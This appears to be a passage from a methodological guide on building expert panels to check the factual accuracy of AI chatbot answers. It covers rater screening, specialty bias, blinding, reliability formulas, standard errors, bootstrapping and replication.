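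The number of seeds can also be misleading if many of them test the same thing. Ten claims about one drug are weaker evidence of a rater's accuracy than ten unrelated claims, because one misunderstanding can affect the rater's answers to all of them. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related seeds, but the correction is for the classical model's calibration score, so a panel giving verdicts would need a different one.

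Finally, the seeds have to resemble the claims the panel will judge. If those claims include both simple facts and judgements of evidence, the organisers should check whether the same raters do well on both kinds. If not, a single set of weights would give some raters too much influence over claims they judge poorly.

### Screening out weak raters

A simpler option is to remove the weakest raters and weight the rest equally. Huang and colleagues describe selecting part of the group as the most popular way to reduce the harm from unreliable weights, and often the most effective. The organisers then only need to identify raters who clearly perform poorly, rather than estimate exactly how good each rater is.

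The next table shows how often two invented panels would be right if the raters' errors were independent, true and false claims were equally common, and each rater were equally accurate on both. The weights are the best possible, based on the raters' true accuracy.

| Accuracy of the five raters | Equal votes, all five | Best possible weights | Equal votes, best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 90%, 60%, 60% | 94.3% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
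| 85%, 85%, 80%, 80%, 80% | 95.7% | 95.7% | 92.7% |

On the first panel, screening works as well as perfect weighting, because perfect weights would give the two weak raters too little influence to change any verdict. On the second panel, perfect weights give the same verdicts as equal votes. Screening makes this panel worse because the two raters it removes were good enough to help correct the others' mistakes.

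A cut-off should remove only raters who are much worse than the rest. With 20 seed questions, requiring at least 15 correct answers would remove 87% of raters whose true accuracy is 60% and only 1% of those whose accuracy is 90%, but it would also remove about 20% of those whose accuracy is 80%. The organisers could give a second set of seed questions to anyone who narrowly fails. They should also look at what the rater got wrong, because someone who misread the rubric may only need it explained.

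The organisers should set separate limits for missed errors and false alarms. They should also replace any raters they remove, or the panel will have fewer people to catch one another's mistakes. The classical model can rely on too few experts. Cooke, Wittmann and colleagues say it gives all the weight to one expert in about a third of its applications. A single expert can provide a good range for an uncertain number, but if a panel relies on one rater's verdicts, the other raters can't outvote that rater when he or she is wrong.

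After screening, the organisers can still test whether weights would help, but they may need a lot of seeds. If the remaining raters are similarly skilled, weighted and equal votes might give different verdicts on only five of 100 hidden seeds. If neither method was better, the weighted verdict would still be right on all five about 3% of the time, and on at least four about 19% of the time. Getting four of the five right would therefore give the organisers little reason to abandon equal votes.

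## Which specialists should rate which claims

Weighted and equal voting both rely on every rater being able to judge every claim, but raters often can't when an answer covers several fields. Suppose someone who has just had a first seizure asks a chatbot when they can drive again. The answer might explain what the medication does, state how long the law bars them from driving and estimate the chance of a second seizure. A neurologist, a lawyer and a statistician could each check one of these claims with confidence, but probably not all three.

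### Three ways to divide the work

Organisers can have every specialist rate every claim, send each claim only to specialists in its field (routing), or route most claims and have everyone rate a common set. The table compares these designs for a hypothetical panel of three doctors, three lawyers and three statisticians who rate 1,000 claims.

| Design | Raters per claim | Verdicts needed | Shows which field's raters are stricter? |
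|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone rates everything | 9 | 9,000 | Yes |
| Routing | 3 | 3,000 | No |
| Routing with 100 common claims | 3, or 9 for common claims | 3,600 | Yes, if all the groups can judge the common claims |

Having every panelist rate every claim is expensive and can make the verdicts less accurate. Suppose the panelists' errors are independent. If the three doctors are each right about a medical claim 90% of the time, their majority verdict is right 97% of the time. Adding votes from the six other members, who are each right 60% of the time, lowers this to 91%.

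Routing avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose the doctors flag 3.4% of a model's medical claims as false and the lawyers flag about 8% of its legal claims. Either of these explanations would fit the lawyers' figure, assuming that they catch 80% of false claims:

| Explanation | Legal claims that are false | True claims the lawyers wrongly flag | Legal claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
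| The lawyers are strict | 3% | 6% | 8% |
| The model is weak on law | 9% | 1% | 8% |

The groups' ratings need some overlap, as with the Rasch model. Without it, the organisers cannot distinguish between these explanations with any analysis, however many claims or lawyers they add.

Routing can also distort comparisons between models, even when the same specialists rate both. Suppose 3% of each model's claims are false in both fields, and the lawyers are the strict group in the table. If 20% of model A's claims are legal and the rest are medical, the panel will flag 4.3% of its claims. If half of model B's claims are legal and half are medical, the panel will flag 5.8%. Model B looks a third worse only because more of its claims are legal. The organisers can correct for this by calculating an error rate for each field and giving the fields the same weights for every model. But they still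 can't tell whether either model is weaker on law than on medicine.

### What to put in the common set

Having every specialist group rate the same claims reveals differences in strictness only if every group can judge those claims. A lawyer who rates a wrong drug dose as accurate may be uninformed rather than lenient. The shared claims should therefore need little specialist knowledge. For example, raters can check whether an article supports a sentence about it if the organisers supply the article. The groups may still apply different standards in their own fields. A lawyer who accepts a rounded figure in a news report may insist on the exact wording of a statute.

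Seed questions can link the two panels more directly. If the lawyers wrongly flag 6% of true legal seeds and the doctors wrongly flag 1% of true medical seeds, the organisers can correct each field's error rate without asking anyone to judge an unfamiliar subject. The seeds have to resemble the ordinary claims in each field.

A small link gives only a rough correction. With one verdict on each of 100 true seeds per field, the 95% confidence interval for this five-point difference would run from about zero to ten points; with 400, it would run from about 2.5 to 7.5. Each field also needs several raters, because one lawyer's strictness does not show that lawyers in general are strict.

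Some claims need specialists from more than one field. If a claim says a trial "proved" that a drug halves the risk of another seizure, a statistician can judge the size and certainty of the effect, and a neurologist can judge which patients it applies to. The organisers can split the claim into parts, or ask each specialist a separate question and count the claim as true only if it passes both checks. A simple vote would treat the two verdicts as competing answers to the same question.

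### Whether specialists favour their own procedures

Research on health care panels shows that panelists' specialties can affect their ratings even when they all have relevant expertise. Most of these studies used the RAND/UCLA method, in which panelists give a rating from 1 to 9 for each type of patient, or "indication".

*Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that rated spinal manipulation for lower back pain. One was all chiropractors, who use the treatment routinely, and the other mixed chiropractors with medical doctors. Both panels were more likely to rate an indication as inappropriate than appropriate, but the all-chiropractor panel chose "appropriate" more often. According to Dynamic Chiropractic's *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low Back Pain*, the mixed panel also included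 a family doctor trained in manipulation, so the comparison did not cleanly separate people who perform manipulation from people who don't. With only one panel of each kind, some of the difference may also have come from the particular people chosen.

*Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* (Herrin, Etchason and colleagues, 1997) reports a similar pattern within a single panel. The panel's three vascular surgeons and six other physicians rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery.

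| Rating | Indications | Surgeons' average | Other physicians' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness | 782 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Necessity | 221 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The difference remained in the final ratings, after the discussion. From these figures, the whole panel's average appropriateness rating works out to 4.7, compared with 5.1 if all nine members had rated like the surgeons. The surgeons also agreed more closely with guidelines from their own professional societies.

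Neither study involved many people, regardless of how many indications they rated. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007) point out in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* that much of this research treats one person's many ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Their study avoided this mistake and had 346 participants in 20 groups. General practitioners (GPs) and mental health professionals rated four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain.

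Raters' profession affected their ratings more than their age or sex did. For chronic fatigue syndrome, mental health professionals initially rated cognitive behavioural therapy about 1.2 points higher than GPs did, after adjustment for other factors. GPs rated antidepressants about 0.3 points higher than the mental health professionals did. Participants then saw their group's ratings, and most groups met to discuss them. The study's estimates imply that this second round would narrow the gap on cognitive behavioural therapy only from 1.2 points to about 1.0.

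Findings in the wider literature are similar. Hutchings and Raine (2006) systematically reviewed the factors that affect judgments produced by formal consensus methods, covering 22 studies of differences between individuals and 30 that compared whole groups. Clinicians who perform a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than those who don't. Country made no consistent difference, and there was little general evidence that panel members' characteristics other than specialty mattered.

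### Better knowledge or professional interest

Specialists may rate their own procedures highly because they know more about them, because they are biased, or for both reasons. A vascular surgeon has seen which patients recover well and may know that an operation has become safer. But surgeons also earn their living and reputation from operating, and they may have chosen the specialty because they believed in it.

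Hutchings and Raine also found that professionals whose work is subject to a performance criterion were more critical of it than other people were, which fits the second explanation. This finding is ambiguous, though, because people who work under a criterion are also the most likely to have noticed its flaws.

Only a comparison with the truth can distinguish between the two explanations, and such comparisons are rare. *Assessing the Predictive Validity of the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method Criteria* (Shekelle, Chassin and Park, 1998) checked a panel's ratings of surgery on the carotid artery in the neck against later randomised trials. The trials confirmed the ratings for 44 indications and refuted none. This is good evidence that a panel can be right before the best evidence is available, but the study tested the panel's combined ratings, not the accuracy of each specialty.

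Hutchings and Raine recommend panels with several specialties because they can take account of a wider range of opinions, but such panels aren't necessarily more accurate. Among 16 English groups that met to rate treatments for fatigue, bowel and back conditions, groups of GPs alone were more likely than mixed groups to agree with the published research. The mental health professionals in the mixed groups knew more about the psychological therapies, but including them did not bring the groups' ratings closer to the evidence.

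Panel organisers can test whether surgeons know more about an operation than other physicians, are biased in favour of it, or both. They can use seed questions containing errors, some that exaggerate the operation's benefits and others that exaggerate its risks. If surgeons simply know more, they should catch more errors of both kinds than other physicians do. If they catch 90% of the exaggerated risks but only 60% of the exaggerated benefits, while other physicians catch 75% of each, the surgeons are both well informed and biased in favour of the operation. The organisers could then keep the surgeons on the panel but add other specialists for claims about the operation's benefits.

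Specialty effects may be smaller for factual claims than in these studies. Whether an operation is worth its risks depends partly on values, which matter less when judging a claim that 2% of patients die within a month. Specialty effects are most likely to reappear when a claim contains words such as "effective", "safe" or "recommended".

### Who rates AI answers now

Most health panels include only one specialty, so they cannot detect whether a rater's specialty affects the ratings. Yang and colleagues classified raters in their review of 71 studies.

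| Raters | Studies |
|---|---|
| Clinicians from one specialty | 51 |
| Clinicians and non-clinicians | 9 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 5 |
| Non-clinicians only | 3 |
| Not clearly reported | 3 |

In 20 of the 51 single-specialty studies, only one or two people rated the answers. Using a single specialty is often sensible when all the questions concern one disease. But if its members share a habit, such as favouring a particular treatment, they will agree closely and the habit will go unnoticed.

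Yang and colleagues also found that some studies matched raters poorly to what they were rating. For example, clinicians judged whether patients would find an answer comprehensible or empathetic, which patients are better placed to judge. Kremer and colleagues matched raters more carefully in their study of answers about connective tissue diseases. Only the rheumatologists rated medical correctness and only the patients rated trustworthiness, while both groups rated empathy and comprehensibility. Both groups ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first most often (59% of the time for patients and 63% for physicians). An overall ranking also reflects how clearly an answer is written, so this agreement does not show that patients could have judged correctness.

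Similar differences appear when people write the criteria. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models*, asked dietitians, mathematics teachers and lay people who had used such services how they would evaluate AI answers. The specialists set detailed criteria based on their professional knowledge, while the lay users concentrated on usability. Specialists should therefore write the rubric for a score that measures only factual accuracy, though lay readers can help by pointing out claims they would misunderstand.

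Borgohain and Mariathas used the HealthBench data for a rare test of whether matching physicians to their specialty reduces disagreement. They found no effect (a coefficient of 0.012 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.40), but the test was weak, and they call it underpowered themselves. The physicians' specialties were not available, so they inferred each one from the kind of question the physician had rated most often. On average, this kind made up only 42% of a physician's cases. Many physicians were probably mislabeled, which would hide much of any real effect.

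Even with correct labels, the test would not show whether specialists are more accurate. If a cardiologist notices an error in a claim about heart drugs and a family doctor misses it, they will disagree because the cardiologist knows more. Matching could therefore improve the verdicts while leaving the disagreement rate unchanged or raising it. A better test would give specialists and non-specialists the same seed questions and compare how many errors they catch.

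Borgohain and Mariathas also compared how often physicians disagreed on questions from different specialties. The rates differed overall, but none of 300 pairwise comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of family medicine cases and 24.1% of emergency medicine cases. Organisers therefore have little reason to assume that some medical fields need a very different kind of panel, though this finding does not extend to law or statistics.

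### Choosing the raters

Organisers usually select experts by credentials. *Multidisciplinary expert consensus on clinical diagnosis and therapies for low back pain* used a panel of 99 experts from several disciplines, all with doctorates and more than 15 years of clinical experience. Such requirements are easy to check, and they exclude people with no relevant training. But a short test on seed questions is better evidence of who can check claims accurately. The test should match each rater's exact specialty, because a knee surgeon may know little about recent trials on back pain.

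Organisers can use quotas to limit the influence of any one profession. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, describe the usual RAND panel as five academics and four practising clinicians, chosen so that no specialty dominates. *A minimum data set*, a project to standardise research on a disease of the spinal cord, allowed spinal surgeons to make up no more than half of its panel and required every member to declare conflicts of interest. For AI answers that compare surgery with drugs, a panel could include a surgeon, a physician who treats the condition without surgery, and an epidemiologist who provides neither treatment.

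Raters should declare any payments from AI companies and any work on a competing product. Some conflicts affect only a few claims. For example, a researcher who ran the trial behind a claim may know the most about it but also has a stake in the verdict. That researcher can give the panel evidence on that claim, leave the verdict to others, and still rate the remaining claims.

### Blinding and abstention

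Raters who know which company's model wrote an answer may judge it by the company's reputation. Kremer and colleagues hid the names of the four systems from both physicians and patients. Removing names is not always enough, as the surgeons' correct guesses in the oral cancer study showed. Rating short claims one at a time should help, because it removes much of an answer's formatting and style. Organisers can also shuffle claims from different models and, at the end, ask raters to guess which model wrote each claim in a sample. If the guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

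Abstention lets raters decline claims outside their competence, including claims the organisers assigned to the wrong person. In the invented panel of nine, accuracy on medical claims would return to the doctors' 97% if all the lawyers and statisticians abstained. The form should offer separate answers for "I am not qualified to judge this" and "the evidence does not settle this". A statistician who doesn't know a drug should choose the first, while a pharmacologist who has read every trial and still cannot decide should choose the second, which is a finding about the claim.

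The rules for combining verdicts have to adjust for abstentions, which could otherwise make a divided panel appear to agree. In *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations for improving understanding* of informed consent, 14 panellists could answer "Don't know", and the organisers recalculated the panel size for each item. A panel of 14 counted as divided if at least five ratings fell at each end of the scale, while a panel of ten needed only three at each end.

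Whether experts abstain depends on their confidence as well as their competence. If cautious experts decline the hardest claims, their more confident colleagues will supply the verdicts, and those colleagues may not be more accurate. Organisers should set a minimum number of verdicts per claim, recruit another specialist when a claim has too few, and report how often each specialty abstained. Dropping claims with too few verdicts would distort the score in the same way as leaving out contested claims.

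### Raters who consult AI tools

Specialists increasingly use AI in their work. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a survey of more than 1,000 physicians in which 45% used the search tool OpenEvidence for clinical questions and 15.6% used ChatGPT. Some raters will probably use the same tools to judge AI answers, perhaps even if the organisers tell them not to.

Raters who see the AI's verdict may adopt it instead of checking it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model made them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's, but did not make them faster. Models scored much better against these labels than against labels from people who had worked without suggestions. For some labels, the F1 score was up to 0.56 higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

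Specialists checking a drug dose may resist a wrong suggestion better than crowdworkers making subjective judgements, but the experiment did not test this. The effect is not limited to subjective judgements, however. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), a paper about AI in education, cites a study in which suggested labels made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. Cases where the AI is wrong matter most to a panel looking for AI errors. If the rater's assistant and the tested model share a misconception, the rater may approve a false claim that the panel was supposed to catch.

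Organisers can check for raters who copy an AI. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes having AI models label the same items, then measuring how well each person's answers match other people's beyond what the AI labels predict. If two raters both flag a claim that the AI passed, they have apparently used their own judgment, while a rater who copies the AI earns no credit. The researchers tested the method's assumptions on two subjective datasets. A factual panel would provide less evidence for telling experts from copiers, because a careful expert and a capable AI model will agree on most claims. The method would also give credit to two experts who shared a mistaken belief.

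A complete ban on AI tools would be hard to enforce and could make verdicts worse, since these tools can find relevant sources quickly. It would be more practical for raters to record a verdict before consulting any AI, then use it only to search for evidence. They would name the tool, avoid the models under test, and cite a passage they had read in the original source. Organisers could compare verdicts before and after the search on seed questions, including some false claims that popular AI tools accept as true. Raters who changed from right to wrong would be relying on the tool too heavily.

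## How many experts and how many answers are needed

The number of experts to recruit and the number of answers they should rate depend on whether the organisers want a reliable verdict on each answer or only a reliable score for the AI model. A hospital that plans to publish checked answers needs a reliable verdict on each one, while a developer comparing two versions of a chatbot needs only a reliable score for each version.

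Raters can agree poorly on single items and still agree well about which system is best. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024), professional translators marked errors in machine translations. The researchers measured how similarly two translators ranked the systems, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For translations into Chinese, the average was only 0.29 on single documents but 0.85 across all the documents both translators had rated.

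### Enough raters for each answer

Averaging several raters' scores cancels some of their individual errors. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how much the reliability improves:

ρₖ = kρ / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the reliability of one rater's scores, such as a single-rater ICC, and ρₖ is the reliability of the average of *k* raters' scores. The five rheumatologists in Kremer and colleagues' study of connective tissue diseases had a single-rater ICC of 0.109, so the formula gives 0.38 for the average of all five. Reaching 0.80, a common target, would take about 33 rheumatologists. The 95% confidence interval for that ICC was 0.091 to 0.129, which corresponds to a panel of about 27 to 40.

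The table applies the formula to three groups of physicians from earlier sections. For the second and third groups, it treats kappa as the reliability of one rater.

| Raters | One rater | Average of three | Average of five | Raters needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rheumatologists | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 33 |
| HealthBench physicians | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 8 |
| German physicians with a reference answer | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 3 |

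A panel of three to five is therefore enough for some tasks but far too small for others. Before recruiting 30 more rheumatologists, the organisers should check whether reliability is low only because the answers are so similar, or because the rubric is vague.

The usual derivation of the Spearman–Brown formula assumes that raters are "parallel", meaning that they all measure the same thing equally precisely. Ellis and Sijtsma (2024), in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that this assumption is stricter than necessary. They studied tests made up of questions, but raters can take the questions' place. If the organisers draw raters at random from a large pool and the raters' errors are uncorrelated, reliability approaches 1 at the rate the formula gives as the panel grows. For small panels whose members judge different qualities, the formula may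 overestimate reliability.

The new raters therefore have to come from the same pool as the first ones and work independently. If the first five are professors and the next 28 are trainees, the projection may be wrong. Shared errors are worse, because the ICC counts them as real differences between answers.

### From single answers to a model's score

A model's score doesn't require such reliable ratings of each answer. Ellis (2012), in *A standard for test reliability in group research*, gives an example in which researchers using a perfectly reliable test need 42 people to detect a difference between two groups. With a test whose reliability is only 0.10, they need 388 to detect the same difference. By the same logic, a panel can make up for noisy verdicts by rating more answers.

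But this works only for errors that vary from answer to answer. A lenient rater is lenient on the first answer and on the thousandth, so adding answers doesn't average the leniency away. Generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates these two kinds of error. In its simplest form, it treats each rating as a sum:

rating = average + answer + rater + remainder

The answer term is how much better or worse an answer is than average, and the rater term is a rater's general leniency. The remainder is everything else, such as a rater's reaction to one particular answer or a lapse in attention. Researchers estimate the variance of each term from existing ratings (a G-study), then use those variances to predict how precise other designs would be (a D-study).

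If *k* raters all judge the same *n* answers, the standard error of the model's average score is:

SE = √[σ²ₐ/n + σ²ᵣ/k + σ²ₑ/(nk)]

The three variances are for the answers, the raters and the remainder. Rating more answers shrinks the first and last terms but not the middle one, which depends only on the number of raters.

In Borgohain and Mariathas' analysis of HealthBench, the variance in physicians' leniency was 0.0043, only about 2% of the total. But with three raters, this variance alone gives a standard error of √(0.0043/3), or 3.8 percentage points, however many answers they rate. The next table shows the standard error in percentage points including the other two terms, using the rough split from the earlier section (0.071 for differences between cases and 0.106 for the remainder).

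| Cases rated by everyone | 3 raters | 10 raters | 30 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

With three raters, leniency becomes the larger source of error after about 75 cases. Rating 10,000 cases instead of 1,000 would take ten times as much work and reduce the standard error by about a tenth of a point.

These figures come from judgements in which responses met the criterion 77% of the time. When raters check individual facts and pass nearly all of them, leniency probably varies by fewer percentage points, but the scores are also much closer together. Suppose raters' flag rates on the same claims have a standard deviation of two percentage points. The average of three raters then has a standard error of 1.2 points, which is larger than the difference between a model with a 3% error rate and one with a 2% error rate.

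### Intervals that are too narrow

Many reports calculate a confidence interval as if every rating were independent. If three raters each judge 1,000 HealthBench cases, they produce 3,000 ratings. This method would give an interval of about ±1.5 points, while the formula above gives ±7.7.

The error gets worse as the number of items grows, because the interval shrinks while the uncertainty from the raters stays the same. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows this for AI judges rather than experts. In simulations, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often as items were added. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

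Even ±7.7 points is optimistic for a panel of three, because it takes the variance in leniency from HealthBench's 186 physicians. If the organisers had to estimate that variance from their own panel, the interval would need to be about twice as wide, because three raters provide very little information about how much raters in general differ. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) gives an example that uses simulated ratings from three AI models. The estimated variance in severity was 0.08, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 4.14.

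### Comparing two models

Most of this uncertainty disappears from a comparison between two models when the same raters judge both. Suppose a strict rater passes 70% of model A's answers and 66% of model B's, while a lenient rater passes 84% and 80%. They disagree by 14 points about each model's score, but both put model A four points ahead. In this example, each rater's leniency shifts both scores equally, so it doesn't affect the difference.

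It drops out completely only if each rater is equally lenient towards both models. A rater who dislikes long answers, for example, may be stricter with the wordier model. If *c* is the correlation between raters' leniency towards the two models, leniency contributes this much to the standard error of the difference:

√[2σ²ᵣ(1 − c)/k]

With the HealthBench variance and a separate panel of three for each model, *c* is zero and the result is 5.4 points. If one panel of three rates all the models and the correlation is 0.9, the result falls to 1.7 points.

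The remaining 1.7 points can still matter, as research on medical imaging shows. In *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, Hillis and Schartz (2018) used data from five radiologists who had read two kinds of MRI scan for 114 patients to plan a comparison of the two kinds. They wanted an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in diagnostic accuracy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six radiologists would need to read scans from 170 patients and five would need 213, but for three radiologists even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Each radiologist would read both kinds of scan, so general differences in skill cancelled out, but some radiologists still gained more than others from one kind.

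These numbers apply if the researchers want conclusions about radiologists in general. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four radiologists for this, and preferably more. If the researchers only want to know which scan is better for the radiologists in the study, they can treat those radiologists as fixed and need considerably fewer patients.

Riley and colleagues tested whether it helps to have the same raters judge every translation system. They repeatedly drew small simulated studies from nearly 140,000 ratings and checked whether a second study confirmed the significant differences found in the first. Rankings were much more stable when one translator judged all the systems' versions of a document than when the researchers assigned translations without this rule. For translations into German, stability roughly doubled. Panels rating AI answers can do this at no extra cost by giving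 all the models' answers to a question to the same raters, in random order and with the models' names hidden.

### Keeping each rater's verdicts together

Pandita and colleagues measured how much results change when researchers account for the same people rating many items. They used DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. From these ratings, they simulated two AI models that also judged the conversations. Both gave ratings like those of the human raters, but the researchers randomly altered 30% of the second model's ratings. A good test should show that the first model matches people better.

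The researchers created new datasets by drawing conversations and raters at random from the real ones. In one method, they drew raters separately for each conversation, which breaks the link between one person's ratings. In the other, they kept all of each person's ratings together. With 5,000 ratings, the *p*-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 with the first method and 0.045 with the second. When they altered only 20% of the second model's ratings, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant result with the first method, but even 50,000 were not enough with the second.

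The effect was larger in a dataset of social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. Finding a significant difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when the researchers ignored the batches and 2,500 when they kept each batch and its raters together. Some of this increase may come from the comments rather than the raters, because the second method also sampled the comments in whole batches.

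Both datasets contain crowd ratings of safety and offence, and people differ on these partly because of their values. Specialists checking facts may differ less in their general standards, so these numbers shouldn't be used to plan an expert panel. The effect should still go in the same direction wherever raters have lasting habits.

### Whether to add answers or raters

The published advice on ratings per item seems contradictory. Riley and colleagues recommend one rater per item, because their rankings were more stable when they used the same number of ratings to cover twice as many documents instead of having two raters per document. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) finds that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures.

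The two groups used the ratings for different purposes. The translators' ratings were used to score systems, so errors on single documents could average out. In the other line of research, human ratings are the standard for judging a model's own responses, so the ratings for each item need to be dependable. An expert panel that scores a chatbot is closer to the first case, while a panel that creates an answer key, or labels for testing an automated grader, is closer to the second.

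For a model's score, the number of different raters matters more than the number of ratings per answer. The next table compares four ways to allocate 3,000 ratings, using the HealthBench variances and assuming the organisers assign cases at random.

| Design | Different cases | Raters per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 raters judge every case | 1,000 | 3 | 3.9 points |
| 30 raters judge every case | 100 | 30 | 3.0 points |
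| 30 raters judge 100 cases each | 1,000 | 3 | 1.6 points |
| 30 raters judge 100 cases each | 3,000 | 1 | 1.4 points |

The third design uses the same number of ratings as the first and has less than half the standard error, but it requires 30 qualified people, each of whom needs training. The fourth is slightly more precise, but with one verdict per case the organisers can't calculate agreement or see which cases are disputed. If a second person rated a random fifth of the cases, the organisers could keep most of the fourth design's benefit and measure agreement on that sample.

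Costs also affect the choice. Ellis gives a formula for the most efficient number of measurements per person, which also works for ratings per answer:

k = √[(1 − ρ)/ρ × b/c]

Here *b* is the cost of preparing an answer for rating and *c* is the cost of one rating. With a single-rater reliability of 0.36, the best number of ratings per answer is about one if preparation costs the same as a rating, and about four if it costs ten times as much. Preparation is expensive when someone has to split the answer into claims and collect evidence. The formula doesn't account for leniency, so it can't be used to decide how many different people should share the work.

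A small pilot, such as ten raters all judging the same 50 answers, can show where to spend the money. If the answer and remainder terms make up most of the projected standard error, the organisers should add answers. If the rater term is larger, they should either recruit more raters or report only the differences between models, with the same raters judging every model.

When errors are rare, the number of claims can also overstate the amount of evidence, because claims from the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. With 15 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1 between them, 1,000 claims provide about as much information as 417 independent ones. Adding questions therefore helps more than using longer answers.

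### Extra ratings for disputed claims

Organisers can save money by collecting two verdicts on every claim and asking for more only when the two differ, but this can bias the score.

The first is a mistake in averaging. In the earlier example with 1,000 claims, raters flagged 5.3% of claims and split on 66. If five more people rated each of those 66 claims and the organisers averaged all the ratings, the flag rate would rise to 6.6%, only because the disputed claims had more ratings. The organisers should first combine the verdicts on each claim and then count every claim once.

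The second bias comes from errors that both raters share, which stay in the score. The same problem occurs in medical research with "discrepant resolution", in which researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect older one and use a third test only where the two disagree. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) explain that this doesn't automatically remove the bias, and that a sounder approach also retests some cases on which the first two tests agreed. A later review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, says that researchers typically advise against the basic version, which retests only the disagreements.

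When a panel rechecks a random sample of the claims its raters agreed on, each sampled claim represents several that nobody rechecked. In this variation on the earlier example, the two raters tend to overlook some of the same kinds of errors, so more false claims are missed by both.

| First two verdicts | Claims | Rechecked | Found false | Estimated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
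| Split | 66 | 66 | 10 | 10 |
| Both pass | 914 | 200 | 2 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 286 | 31 | 38 |

The organisers rechecked 200 of the 914 claims that both raters passed and found two errors. Each error in that sample counts as 914/200, or about 4.6 errors, which brings the estimated error rate to 3.8%, compared with 2.9% if they had rechecked only the flagged claims. But two errors are too few for a precise estimate, and the 914 claims could contain anywhere from two to about 30. The sample of claims that both raters passed therefore needs to be large, even though most of them will be correct.

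The organisers should decide in advance when to request extra ratings and use the same rule for every model. If they recheck surprising results only for the model they expect to win, they will find more wrongly flagged claims for that model than for its rivals.

### Calculating the interval by resampling

The standard error formula is awkward to use when some ratings are missing or raters judge different numbers of answers. Bootstrapping is often easier. It involves drawing many random samples from the panel's data, calculating the score for each and measuring how much the scores vary. The usual bootstrap draws single ratings, which repeats the mistake of treating them as independent.

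Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, analyses a version that draws answers and raters separately:

1. Put the ratings in a table with a row for each answer and a column for each rater.
2. Draw as many rows as there are in the table, at random and with replacement, so that some answers appear twice and others not at all.
3. Draw the columns in the same way.
4. Calculate the score from the ratings where the chosen rows and columns meet, leaving any gaps empty.
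5. Repeat the process several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the scores as the interval.

Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind. Owen shows that this one tends to give slightly too wide intervals when there are many rows and many columns, which is a much smaller problem than the very narrow intervals from drawing single ratings. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the idea to more than two factors, so organisers could also resample question topics.

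Some panels need small changes to the procedure. If the raters judged separate claims, each row should be a whole answer with all its claims. To compare two models, each row should contain both models' answers to one question, and the computer should calculate the difference between the models each time. If the raters discussed their verdicts in groups, the computer should draw whole groups of raters.

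Bootstrapping can't make up for a very small panel. Resampling three raters with replacement gives only ten possible combinations, and on average it understates the variance from differences in leniency by a third. With so few raters, it is more honest to resample only the answers and state that the interval describes how these three people would score the model on new questions, not how three other specialists would score it.

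## Whether a second panel would reach the same result

Standard errors and resampling estimate how much a second panel's score might differ from the first panel's, but the estimates are valid only if both panels apply the protocol in the same way. The direct test is to recruit a second panel and compare the results.

### Three ways to repeat a study

Another team can rerun the calculations on the original verdicts to check for coding mistakes and see whether the score depends on choices such as how to count abstentions. It can also have new specialists rate the original answers to test whether the verdicts depend on who gave them. Or it can put the questions to the AI model again and have a new panel rate the new answers. This tests whether the result holds beyond one batch of answers, but if the score changes, either the panel or the answers could be the cause.

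The team can separate these two causes by having the new panel also rate the old answers, unmarked and mixed in with the new ones. The error rates in the table are invented.

| | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Fresh answers | Not rated | 6.0% |

Half of the increase from 3% to 6% came from the second panel's stricter judgement and half from the fresh answers. If the second panel had rated only the fresh answers, the team might have concluded that the model now makes twice as many errors.

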